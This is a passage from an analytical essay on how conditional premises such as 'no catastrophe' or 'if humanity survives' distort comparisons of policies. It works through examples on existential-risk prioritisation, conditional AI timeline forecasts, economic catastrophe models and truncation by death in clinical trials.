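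Forecasts made "on the condition that there is no catastrophe" can lead to the same error. Suppose there are five equally likely futures with values of 100, 100, 40, 10 and 10, and only the last two contain a catastrophe. The average is 80 without a catastrophe and 10 with one. A new monitoring agency then uses a broader definition that also counts an accident in the third future as a catastrophe. The two averages rise to 100 and 20, but the average across all five futures is still 52. The agency seems to help in both cases only because it has lowered the probability of "no catastrophe" from 60% to 40%.

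The premise must be equally probable under both options, but it doesn't have to hold in the same futures. If a treaty prevents one war but provokes another that is equally likely, the chance of "no war" is unchanged and the sure-thing principle still applies.

### Three programmes under "no nuclear war"

Suppose a government can fund one of three programmes, and its advisers compare them on the premise that there will be no nuclear war. Programme A would save 1,000 lives and Programme B 800, but both depend on hospitals and supply chains that a war would destroy. Programme C would save 850 lives with or without a war. None of the programmes affects p, the probability that there is no war.

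| | Lives saved if no war | Lives saved if war | Expected lives saved at p = 0.9 | Expected lives saved at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 800 |
| Programme B | 800 | 0 | 720 | 640 |
| Programme C | 850 | 850 | 850 | 850 |

The premise cancels between Programmes A and B. They are worth the same if war comes, so Programme A is better at any p above zero. Advisers can agree on this even if they disagree completely about the risk of war.

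The premise that there will be no war doesn't cancel between Programmes A and C. Programme A saves 150 more lives than Programme C without a war and 850 fewer with one, so the break-even probability of avoiding war is 850 ÷ (150 + 850) = 0.85. Advisers who put that probability at 87% and 99% will both choose Programme A, while advisers who put it at 84% and 86% will choose different programmes. The advisers therefore need to spend time on the probability of war only if they think it might be close to 15%.

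The premise cancels between Programmes B and C, by the sure-thing principle, because Programme C saves more lives whether or not the premise holds. Its advantage grows when the advisers take the risk of war into account, from 50 lives under the premise to 130 at p = 0.9 and 210 at p = 0.8. Multiplying a gap by p gives the right answer only when the two options do equally well if the premise fails.

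These results also depend on the assumption that none of the programmes affects the chance of war, and that assumption must hold almost exactly. The table leaves out the people a war would kill, which is safe only if their expected number is the same under every programme. If a war would kill 100 million people, Programme A would lose its advantage over Programme B at p = 0.9 if it raised the chance of war by just 1.8 in a million. Nobody can forecast war that precisely, so the advisers need an argument about causes instead. They could reasonably say that a vaccination campaign couldn't plausibly start a war, but they couldn't say the same about a missile shield.

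### Adding the cost

The gap between Programmes A and B is 200 lives under the premise but only 180 at p = 0.9. This difference can matter if Programme A costs more and the extra money could save 190 lives elsewhere, whether or not there is a war. An adviser who leaves out the premise will calculate that Programme A saves 810 lives, compared with 800 for Programme B and the other use of the money combined. Once the 10% chance of war is included, Programme A saves 710 and the alternative saves 720. Programme A is the better choice only if the chance of avoiding war is above 95%.

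The result depends on when the cost arises. If the alternative use of the money would also save lives only if there is no war, its value at p = 0.9 falls to 171 lives. That is less than Programme A's 180, so Programme A is ahead again and the premise cancels as before.

A fixed limit on the cost per life saved causes the same difficulty. Suppose that the government pays for any programme that saves a life for $5,000 or less, and that Programme A costs $4.8 million, all spent now. The cost per life saved is $4,800 under the premise but $5,333 at p = 0.9, so the programme no longer qualifies.

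| Result of the comparison | When it survives leaving the premise out | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The premise is equally likely under both options, and the one that is better under the premise is no worse if the premise fails | Programme A beats Programme B at any p above 0, but beats Programme C only above 0.85 |
| Ratio | The premise is equally likely under both options, and both are worth nothing if it fails (or their ratio stays the same) | Programme A saves 1.25 times as many lives as Programme B at any p |
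| Difference | The premise is equally likely under both options, and the gap is the same whether it holds or fails; if the options match when it fails, multiply the gap by p | The gap of 200 lives between Programmes A and B is 180 at p = 0.9 |
| Cost threshold | The premise is equally likely under both options, they match if it fails, and the extra cost arises only if it holds; if the cost arises either way, multiply the threshold by p | Programme A is worth an extra cost of up to 180 lives at p = 0.9, where the premise alone suggests 200 |

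### Forecasts that assume nobody slows AI down

Some of the most prominent current forecasts about AI rest on a premise that policy can change. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly estimates when AI will reach various milestones. In August 2026 it clarified that its dates are conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", for example without government intervention to slow it down. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns. The group admitted that it hadn't thought much about this, and that some of its forecasters had been assuming the opposite.

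The dates have since moved closer. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence was an estimate from METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusion. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He adds in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the dates will be later if companies or governments limit the pace.

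The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so a government can't use its dates alone to decide whether to pass a law that would slow AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 60% chance that AI develops as fast as it can without a law, and that an effective law would reduce this to zero. The risk of disaster is 30% at full speed and 20% at a slower pace. The risk is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% = 26% without the law and 20% with it. An analyst who assumed full speed in both cases would count the law's cost to companies but miss this benefit, so the law would look like a waste of money.

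To compare the two policies, the analyst needs to know how likely a slowdown is with and without the law, when the milestones would arrive in a slowdown, and how much good the extra time would do. The AI Futures Project may be able to help with the dates, because its model can now estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. Even people who want a slowdown disagree about the value of extra time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. He reads Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as believing that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough.

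The premise may also be failing already. In September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On November 30, Amodei wrote in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling such a delay "very substantial" in a race this close.

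If six weeks counts as substantial, the condition of the November forecast had failed before the forecast came out. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in a stock-market filing on October 26. The forecasters presumably mean something much longer, since Lifland talks about years. The post also argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knows when it originally planned to start. A premise about the pace of AI is hard to use if people can't agree on whether it has failed.

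Other measures could have larger effects. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and it wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading company. If four generations separated today's systems from a superhuman AI researcher, waits of that length would add at most 240 to 360 days, and less if the companies made progress with their older models while they waited. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit on AI that improves itself among Amodei's principles for legislation. Six companies at a White House meeting on December 3 agreed on dates for hiring auditors and setting up internal controls, but CNA's report on the meeting, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), does not list a speed limit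 among their commitments.

The AI Futures dates are still useful for showing how little time there may be if nobody acts, and Lifland and colleagues use them this way when they call for a pause. They can also help in choosing between options that don't affect the pace of AI, such as two safety research projects, but even then the premise may not cancel. Suppose a one-year project would be worth 100 if AI develops at full speed and 60 if it slows down, while a five-year project would be worth 40 and 160. The short project is better under the premise, but it is better overall only if the chance of full speed is above 62.5%. Mowshowitz's advice for 2027 allows for both cases by warning against plans that need more time than a fast timeline would leave and plans that have no fallback if AI takes longer.

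## Comparing hazards that share a background of other hazards

When the government chose between Programmes A, B and C, nuclear war was a background danger that none of them affected. But people also compare plans for removing the hazards themselves, and then each hazard is part of the background to the others.

If two independent hazards have probabilities x and y of ending humanity this century, humanity's chance of surviving both is (1 − x)(1 − y). Removing the first hazard would raise that chance to 1 − y, a gain of x(1 − y). Removing the second would raise it by y(1 − x).

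If x is 10% and y is 90%, the chance of survival is 9%. It would be 10% without the first hazard and 90% without the second, so the gains are 1 point and 81 points. The second hazard is nine times as likely as the first, but removing it does 81 times as much good. This is because removing the smaller hazard helps only if the larger one doesn't strike, which is true in one future in ten, while removing the larger one helps in nine futures in ten that the smaller one would spare. (The ratio of the gains is the ratio of the odds, which are 1 to 9 for the first hazard and 9 to 1 for the second.)

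If two independent hazards cost the same to remove, removing the larger one is always better. When the costs differ, the choice also depends on the ratio of the benefits. Suppose a 90% hazard costs 20 times as much to remove as a 10% hazard. An analyst who compared them by size would judge the larger one nine times as important and choose to remove the smaller one, but removing the larger one adds about four times as much to the chance of survival per dollar.

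If we add a third independent hazard with probability z that neither plan affects, both gains are multiplied by 1 − z. At z = 50% they are 0.5 and 40.5 points, and their ratio is still 81. The third hazard therefore cancels out of the comparison between the plans, but it matters if we weigh either gain against a cost due now.

The first two hazards don't cancel in the same way, because two forecasters can use the same words for different premises. Each may assume that "no other catastrophe happens first". In a forecast of AI risk, the other catastrophes include pandemics but not AI, while in a forecast of pandemic risk they include AI but not pandemics. Both forecasts may be correct, but they don't share a premise that we can leave out of the comparison.

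### How much this matters at realistic levels of risk

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses these effects in Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which are risks of extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. According to the philosopher Adam Elga, Ord notes there that these effects make very little difference when all the risks are close to zero.

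Ord's estimates are mostly in that range. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post that reproduces them, gives about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI over the next 100 years and about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. AI is therefore 100 times as large a risk, and if the two are independent, removing it would reduce the total risk by 111 times as much as removing nuclear war would. Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so a correction of 11% is hardly worth making.

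The correction is larger for people who are more pessimistic. Suppose someone accepted Williams's reported 70% chance of extinction from AI within three years without regulation or a slowdown, and put the independent chance of extinction from a pandemic over the same period at 3%. They would consider AI 23 times as large a risk as a pandemic, but removing the AI risk would lower the total chance of extinction by 75 times as much as removing the pandemic risk.

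The same reasoning applies to plans that only reduce a hazard, as most do. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4% chance of surviving and another that it has a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it makes the overall chance of survival 3.6% rather than 3.2%.

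They also worked out how to divide a budget between such hazards, assuming that each extra dollar spent on a given hazard raises the chance of surviving it by the same amount. For each hazard, they divide the chance of surviving it by the amount a dollar adds to that chance. Money goes first to the hazard with the lowest ratio, and other hazards get a share once that ratio rises to match theirs.

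For example, suppose humanity has a 20% chance of surviving one hazard and a 50% chance of surviving another. Spending the whole budget on one hazard would add 30 percentage points to the first chance or 40 to the second. Spending it all on the second, where it adds more points, would raise the chance of surviving both from 10% to 18%. An even split would raise it to 24.5%, and spending everything on the first would raise it to 25%. The best split, with 79% spent on the first, would raise it to 25.5%.

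In the first experiment by Elga and his colleagues, 783 people in the United States divided an imaginary $100 million among three projects, each aimed at a different existential risk. On average, they spread the money too evenly. They rightly gave more to risks that money would reduce by more, but too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each with its effect on the total risk, rather than a list of separate projects.

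One reader objected that the odds in the paper's example were far worse than real ones. The three disasters had chances of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all of them. If every risk is 10% or lower, the reader argued, we can just add up the reductions in risk. Elga agreed that equal improvements then differ only modestly in value. A small improvement against a hazard with 90% survival is worth 10% more than the same improvement against one with 99% survival. The experiment shows that people misjudge such problems, but it doesn't show that much of the money now spent on existential risk is misallocated.

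### Hazards that strike in the same futures

The formulas so far assume independence. In general, removing a hazard gains only the futures in which it strikes and nothing else does. If two hazards each have a 10% chance, the gain depends on how often they coincide:

| How the two hazards are related | Total risk | Gain from removing one | Gain from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 20% | 10 points | 20 points |
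| They are independent | 19% | 9 points | 19 points |
| They strike in the same futures | 10% | 0 points | 10 points |

In the last row, both hazards might strike if and only if governments lose control of dangerous technology. Preventing an engineered pandemic would then save nobody from the AI catastrophe, which happens in the same futures. A plan that kept governments in control would gain all 10 points, even though "loss of control by governments" may not be on anyone's list of hazards.

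With only two hazards, the overlap doesn't change which is better to remove, because it reduces the gain from removing either one by the same amount. For the hazards of 10% and 90%, the gains are 10 and 90 percentage points if they never coincide, 1 and 81 if they are independent, and 0 and 80 if the smaller strikes only where the larger does. The gap is 80 points each time, but the ratio of the larger gain to the smaller rises from 9 to infinity. Ord also observes that large risks become even more important relative to small ones as risks become more correlated.

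A third hazard can change how two others rank if it overlaps more with one than with the other. Suppose AI would end humanity in 10 futures out of 100, a pandemic in another 8, and nuclear war in 10, of which 6 are also AI futures and none are pandemic futures. Removing the AI hazard then saves only 4 futures, while removing the pandemic saves 8, even though AI is the larger hazard.

We can still set war aside here, provided that the forecasts are conditional on war not happening. Of the 90 futures without war, AI ends 4 and a pandemic ends 8, so the conditional forecasts are 4.4% and 8.9%, in the right order. If the forecasters instead imagine a world in which war can't happen, they may answer 10% and 8% and get the order wrong. Garrabrant prefers this reading of "no catastrophe first", but it is wrong for this choice because war will still be possible whichever hazard the government removes.

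One hazard can also cause another. The wiki entry *compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change, which might raise international tension and so set off an AI race. Suppose a climate crisis has a 20% chance of happening and would never kill everyone by itself, but would raise the risk of extinction from AI from 10% to 20%. The total risk is then 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%. Preventing the crisis would reduce the total by 2 percentage points, to 10%, even though the crisis would count as zero in a list of direct causes of extinction.

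### Hazards that come one after another

A list of the causes of extinction can mislead even when the hazards are independent, because only one hazard can end humanity. If an early hazard has a 40% chance of doing so, and a later one has a 50% chance if humanity survives the first, the list will show 40% for the early hazard, 30% for the later one and 30% for survival. The later hazard has the lower figure only because it comes second.

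Yet removing the later hazard saves more futures. Without the early hazard, all 100 futures reach the later one and 50 survive, a gain of 20. Without the later hazard, 60 survive, a gain of 30. Removing the early hazard gains less because the later one would still end 20 of the 40 futures that the early one ends now. The 30 futures that the later hazard ends have already escaped the early one, so removing the later hazard saves all of them.

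This makes forecasts of the form "the chance that X causes extinction by 2100" a poor guide to priorities if the hazards are large and come at different times. The forecasts of late pandemics in the tournament that Clancy used had the same problem. To compare plans for removing hazards, we should ask forecasters how much total risk would remain without each hazard. In this example, the total risk is 70%, and it would fall to 50% without the early hazard and to 40% without the later one.

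The years people live during the period matter, as well as whether they survive to its end. In half of the futures saved from the early hazard, people live until the later one strikes. If the two hazards are decades apart, those extra years could be enough of a benefit to make the early hazard the better one to remove.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Removing one extinction hazard is worth less when another remains, because the people saved may die anyway. When people would survive a catastrophe but become poorer, the other hazard can instead raise the value of removing the first. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows this with an example in which two catastrophes are each certain to halve consumption (what people spend on goods and services) at some future date unless society averts them.

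Consumption is 1 today, and would be 1 later if society averted both catastrophes at no cost. Economists use a number called relative risk aversion to describe how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. Martin and Pindyck set it at 2, which makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to someone whose consumption has halved. Welfare at each date is then −1 divided by consumption, and total welfare is the sum for the two dates. (A number closer to zero is better.)

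They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption at both dates that society would give up to avert it. The answer depends on which other catastrophes are coming:

- If there is only one catastrophe, doing nothing leaves consumption of 1 and then 0.5, so welfare is −1 − 2 = −3. Giving up a third leaves 0.667 at both dates, and welfare is again −3. Society would therefore pay up to 33%.
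- If the other catastrophe is also coming, doing nothing leaves 1 and then 0.25, so welfare is −5. Giving up 40% to avert one of them leaves 0.6 and then 0.3, and welfare is also −5. Society would pay up to 40%.
- To avert both, society would give up 60%, which leaves 0.4 at both dates and welfare of −5.

The second catastrophe raises the value of averting the first from 33% to 40%. But society would pay 60% to avert both, not 80%, because each further sacrifice hurts more when people have less left.

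Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, with the second 35% coming out of what remains after the first.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Each project seems worthwhile when judged separately, because society would pay 40% for it and it costs 35%. But society should carry out only one of them. Once one catastrophe is averted, averting the other is worth just 33% of the remaining consumption, which is less than it costs. For the same reason, society shouldn't pay 35% to avert the first catastrophe if the second was never a threat. An analyst who studied each catastrophe as if there were no others would reject both projects, while an analyst who treated the other catastrophe as a fixed background threat would accept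 both.

Two effects explain why background risk raises the value of averting a catastrophe here. If another catastrophe has already halved consumption, the next one takes half of a smaller amount, which makes the loss smaller. But people are poorer by then, so each dollar they lose matters more. Martin and Pindyck show that the second effect is stronger only if relative risk aversion is above 1. Redoing their example with lower values gives:

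| Relative risk aversion | Willingness to pay if there is one catastrophe | Willingness to pay for the same one if there are two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 17% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 33% | 40% |

If risk aversion is 0, every unit of consumption counts the same, just as every percentage point of survival probability did in the extinction cases, so background risk again lowers the value of prevention. Martin and Pindyck cite risk-aversion estimates of 2 to 5 from finance and macroeconomics. At those levels, background risk should normally raise the value of preventing catastrophes that leave survivors.

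Their method can't value extinction directly, because welfare falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. They include deaths by converting them into lost consumption. They calculate that society would pay as much to avoid a given chance of death as to avoid a percentage fall in consumption at least five times as large.

### Choosing among seven catastrophes

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, catastrophes arrive at random and can occur more than once. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe as the change in welfare. Their formulas imply that this change equals the catastrophe's own contribution to expected harm divided by a term for the whole background. That term is the same for every catastrophe, so background risk doesn't affect which of two catastrophes is more valuable to avert, though it does affect whether averting either is worth the cost, as in the extinction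 case.

To show how governments might use the model, they made rough estimates for seven catastrophes: a "mega-virus", climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. For example, they estimated that the mega-virus had a rate of 2% a year and that preventing it would cost 2% of consumption for ever. The climate catastrophe had a rate of 0.4% a year and would reduce consumption by an expected 20%, and preventing it would cost 4% of consumption for ever.

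With risk aversion of 2, society's willingness to pay to prevent each of the seven catastrophes exceeded the cost. It ranged from 1.1% of consumption for earthquakes, against a cost of 1%, to 15.9% for the virus. But the best policy was to prevent only five, leaving out climate change and earthquakes. Society would have paid almost the same to prevent climate change (4.8%) as bioterrorism (4.7%), but preventing climate change cost 4% and preventing bioterrorism cost 3%. With society already paying to prevent the other five, the small surplus from preventing climate change no longer justified preventing it.

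With risk aversion of 4, the best policy included preventing climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Higher risk aversion gives more weight to rare but severe losses, and willingness to pay to prevent the climate catastrophe rose to 18%, compared with 7.9% for bioterrorism. Martin and Pindyck stress that the figures are speculative, so the result is weak evidence on how to respond to climate change, but better evidence against approving projects one at a time.

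Society also cannot solve the problem by ranking projects and working down the list. In another of their examples, averting the first of three catastrophes costs a third of consumption and is worth half. Averting each of the others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. If society can avert only one, it should choose the first, but the best plan overall is to avert only the other two.

These complications arise when the projects are large relative to the economy, or when there are many small ones. Suppose society faces many identical small catastrophes, and averting each one costs 1.5% of consumption and brings a benefit worth 2%. At a risk aversion of 2, society should avert only 17 of them. A few projects that cost a tiny share of consumption don't make people noticeably poorer, so the ordinary cost-benefit test still works for them, as long as the benefit estimates allow for background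 risk.

### Risk in later centuries

Hazards that come long after a decision are also part of its background. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, often overestimate the value of reducing existential risk because they ignore later risk. Another mistake it lists is confusing the risk over a single period with the total over many. With a 20% risk in every century, the chance of surviving 50 centuries is about 0.001%. To raise that chance to 1%, humanity would have to cut the risk in every century to 8.8%, which is far harder than cutting one century's risk by one percentage point.

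A simple model shows what background risk does. Every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and every century that humanity survives has the same value v. If humanity gets through this century, it gains v for this one, v for the next with probability 1 − r, v for the one after with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The total is

v × [1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = v ÷ r.

Cutting this century's risk, r, by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. Survival leads to a future worth v ÷ r, so the gain is f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v, which does not depend on r. A 10% cut is therefore worth a tenth of a century. If r is 20%, the cut adds 2 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5 centuries. If r is 1%, it adds 0.1 points to the chance of reaching one worth 100.

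Ignoring the later risk would make this figure far larger. Someone who believed that humanity would last 10,000 centuries if it survived this one would value the same 2 points at 200 centuries rather than a tenth of a century.

Later risk still cancels when comparing two ways of reducing this century's risk, because it affects the value of surviving in the same way for both. It may not cancel if one of the plans has lasting effects. For example, a plan that cuts this century's risk by 10% is worth 0.1 centuries whatever the risk per century, r, is. A plan that cuts every century's risk by 1% is worth about 0.05 centuries if r is 20%, but 1.01 centuries if r is 1%.

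Whether to reduce extinction risk at all can also depend on the risk in later centuries. Suppose an anti-poverty programme would immediately do good worth half a century's value, without affecting survival. A 10% cut in extinction risk would be worth less than the programme if the risk were the same in every century. This result also depends on every century having the same value. If each century were worth 1% more than the one before, a 10% cut would gain 0.10 centuries at a constant risk of 20% and 0.20 at 2%.

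### If the danger is temporary

The usual reply to this argument is that humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period that will be followed by a much safer one. Clancy considers it possible that AI will build defences against bioweapons, which would end one hazard in this way. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century gives humanity an expected 1,000 more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, then gains an expected 20 centuries, which is 200 times the figure for constant risk and 40 times the value of the programme against poverty.

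The reply depends on the danger ending soon. If the risk stays at 20% for several centuries before it falls to 0.1%, humanity has to survive all of them to reach the safe period, and a 10% cut in the first century's risk is worth much less:

| Length of the dangerous period, including this century | Value of a 10% cut in this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 8.3 centuries |
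| 20 centuries | 0.39 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.10 centuries |

The fall in risk also has to be large. If this century's risk is 20% and later ones settle at 5%, the cut gains only 0.4 centuries, so the programme against poverty is better again. People who expect a time of perils therefore need reasons to think that the danger will be brief and followed by near-total safety. A high estimate of this century's risk isn't enough, because it could also indicate high risk in later centuries.

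There is little evidence to settle the matter. Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the chance that civilization will collapse beyond recovery within 1,000 years under several assumptions about how the danger changes over time, including a time of perils. The median estimate ranged from about 1% to about 49%, even after he adjusted the models to fit forecasts from the tournament that Clancy used. Almost all of that range came from the choice of model. Two people who accept the same forecasts up to 2100 can therefore agree on which hazard to tackle this century and still disagree by a factor of hundreds about how much good the money would do compared with spending it on poverty.

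## When the shared premise is survival itself

Advisers often compare policies against catastrophe on the premise "if humanity survives", although the purpose of those policies is to change the chance of survival. The premise therefore isn't equally likely under every option, and it fails the test for cancelling. A survivor-only comparison, which looks only at the cases in which humanity survives, can then pick the wrong policy even when every forecast in it is correct. Take 100 equally likely futures:

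| Futures | Value under the cautious policy | Value under the risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 each | 100 each |
| 30 | 40 each | Humanity does not survive |
| 10 | Humanity does not survive | Humanity does not survive |
| Average among survivors | 80 | 100 |
| Average over all 100, with non-survival worth 0 | 72 | 60 |

If an adviser compares how well off humanity is under each policy if it survives, the risky policy leads by an average of 100 to 80. Yet it improves none of the futures. Sixty are the same under both policies, ten end in extinction under both, and in the other 30 only the risky policy ends humanity. Under the safer policy, humanity survives in those 30 futures but is poorer than in the 60, so losing them raises the risky policy's average. The arithmetic is the same as in the Will Rogers joke, except that these futures drop out of the comparison instead of moving to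 another group.

The risky policy could look better even if it did only harm. If it lowered the value of the 60 shared futures from 100 to 95, it would be worse than the cautious policy in 90 futures and better in none, but its surviving futures would still average 95, compared with 80 for the cautious policy.

Futures that only a cautious policy can save may well be worse than the rest, because a world that comes close to destroying itself probably has other troubles too. But comparing only the surviving futures would mislead even if these were just as good. If the 30 futures were worth 100 each, surviving futures would average 100 under both policies, and the adviser would rate the policies equal even though the cautious one saves 30 more futures.

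### Truncation by death

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare patients' quality of life and some patients die before anyone can measure it. Statisticians call this truncation by death. Chiba and VanderWeele (2011), in *A Simple Method for Principal Strata Effects*, warn that comparing only the survivors can give biased results even in a randomized trial. Researchers assign the treatments at random, but the treatments may affect who survives. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* notes that the bias arises, for example, if a treatment prolongs the lives of frail patients. Those patients then lower the average of the group that received the better treatment.

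The statistician Donald Rubin encountered the problem in the early 1990s while consulting on a drug for ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. The trial was to measure patients' lung capacity after two years, and many did not live that long. Others on the project had been treating the dead patients' results as missing data, like answers on a lost questionnaire. Rubin thought this was a mistake, because a dead patient has no quality of life to estimate.

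Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, instead sorts patients into four groups, according to whether they would survive with the drug and whether they would survive without it. He illustrates this with invented figures:

| Group | Share of patients | Quality of life with the drug | Quality of life without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would live either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
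| Would live only with the drug | 40% | 600 | Dead |
| Would live only without the drug | 20% | Dead | 800 |
| Would die either way | 20% | Dead | Dead |

The drug raises the survival rate from 40% to 60%, and it improves quality of life by 200 points for patients who would survive with or without it. But survivors who took the drug have an average quality of life of 700, and survivors who didn't have an average of 750, so a researcher who compared them would wrongly conclude that the drug saves lives but lowers their quality. The comparison is misleading because the treated survivors include patients whom the drug saved, at 600, and the untreated survivors include patients whom it would have killed, at 800.

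Patients who would live either way are called always-survivors, and the average effect on them is the survivor average causal effect. This effect is 200 for Rubin's drug and zero for the two policies, because the always-survivors there are the 60 futures worth 100 under both. *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki, 2026) shows that a survivor-only comparison can find a difference even when this effect is zero. If the treatment never kills anyone, that difference disappears only when the patients it saves do as well as those who would have lived anyway.

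Nobody can pick out the always-survivors from the results of a trial. A patient who takes the drug and lives might have lived or died without it, and the trial shows only what happened with the drug. Even after a huge trial of Rubin's drug, researchers could say only that its effect on always-survivors was between −200 and 200. They could narrow the range by assuming that the drug never kills anyone, or that always-survivors are healthier on average than other survivors. But both assumptions are false in the example, and making either or both excludes the true figure of 200 from the range.

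If lung tests taken before treatment sorted patients neatly into the four groups, researchers could compare patients within the same group. Rubin used such tests in the real ALS study. There is no trial of policies against extinction and only one history, so a forecaster has to assume how the futures divide into groups, as in the example with 100 futures.

### Why the effect on always-survivors does not settle the choice

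Even a perfect estimate of the survivor average causal effect may be a poor basis for a decision. Someone who relied on it alone would think the two policies equally good and would choose the risky one if it cost a dollar less.

Medical researchers make a similar complaint. *Causal Inference for All* (Zhao, Stensrud and Wang, 2026) says the effect has had little practical use, partly because it describes an unknown and often healthier group of patients, while doctors must treat everyone. A recommendation based on it could expose the other patients to a useless or even harmful treatment. Joffe (2011), in *Principal Stratification and Attribution Prohibition*, thinks the basic insights of Rubin's approach are important but have been taken too far.

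The approach also has defenders. In a panel discussion at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that nobody knows which people would catch HIV with or without a vaccine, either in the trial or in the next population. Devan Mehrotra replied that his team had planned the main analysis of a landmark trial around such a group, for a vaccine that was less likely to prevent infection. Such a vaccine is a favourable case for the approach, because if it hardly changes who gets infected, nearly everyone infected in the trial would have been infected either way, and a simple comparison of infected people is almost right. Similarly, the effect on always-survivors is most useful for choosing between policies when the policies hardly change the chance of survival, which is when the premise nearly cancels anyway.

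### Other ways to count the dead

The most direct alternative is to give death a score and average over all patients. If death scores 0, the average is 0.6 × 700 = 420 with Rubin's drug and 0.4 × 750 = 300 without it. *Statistical methods and graphical displays of quality of life with survival outcomes* accepts this method where a score for death makes sense, but notes that few quality-of-life questionnaires define one.

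Rubin objects that such a score mixes facts with value judgments. He writes that a weak 90-year-old might prefer a quality of life of 600 to death, while an Olympic athlete might not. On his figures, the drug is better on average if death scores below 600, so the two patients could reasonably disagree about whether to take it.

Rubin also considers a version in which the four groups are equal in size. Half the patients then survive with or without the drug, and if death scores 0, both choices are worth 375. He still prefers the drug, because it helps the always-survivors and does not change the survival rate. But this is also a value judgment, because the drug saves patients who will score 600 and kills the same number who would have scored 800, and he treats the two as balancing out. When options differ in who survives, somebody has to decide what the lost lives or futures were worth. Giving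 non-survival a score makes that decision explicit, and the method works equally well when the comparison concerns a single civilization.

Researchers who don't want to choose a score can rank death below every other outcome. Ortholand, Lee and Bind (2026), in *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death*, describe a measure of how often patients would do better under one treatment than the other. They point out that people with a fatal chronic disease may reasonably prefer a shorter life to a longer one with severe disability, so even the ranking is open to dispute.

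Ranking policies also leaves out how much better one is than another. The cautious policy wins because it is better in 30 of the 100 futures and equal in the other 70. But if the risky policy raised the value of each of the 60 shared futures from 100 to 101 units, it would win by 60 futures to 30, even though it would lose 1,200 units to gain 60.

Ortholand and her colleagues recommend reporting the survivor average causal effect next to the effect on average survival time. For the two policies, the comparable figures would be a zero effect on the always-survivors and a 30-point difference in the chance of survival. Reporting both figures describes the options clearly. It also settles the choice if one option is better for the always-survivors and saves futures worth having without losing any, but not if one policy improves the shared futures and the other saves more futures.

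Researchers could also ask the hazard-removed question of how patients would have fared if nobody had died. *The estimands framework*, a primer on international guidelines for clinical trials, says that researchers usually can't give this question a clear meaning. The question also doesn't help compare the two policies, because it assumes away the main difference between them.

### Splitting the treatment or the time

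Zhao and colleagues describe a newer approach, "separable effects", which treats a drug as a combination of two components, one acting on survival and the other on quality of life. Researchers ask what would happen if they changed the second component and left the first alone. They could in principle check the answer in a trial with four groups, one for each combination of the components, whereas no trial could identify the always-survivors.

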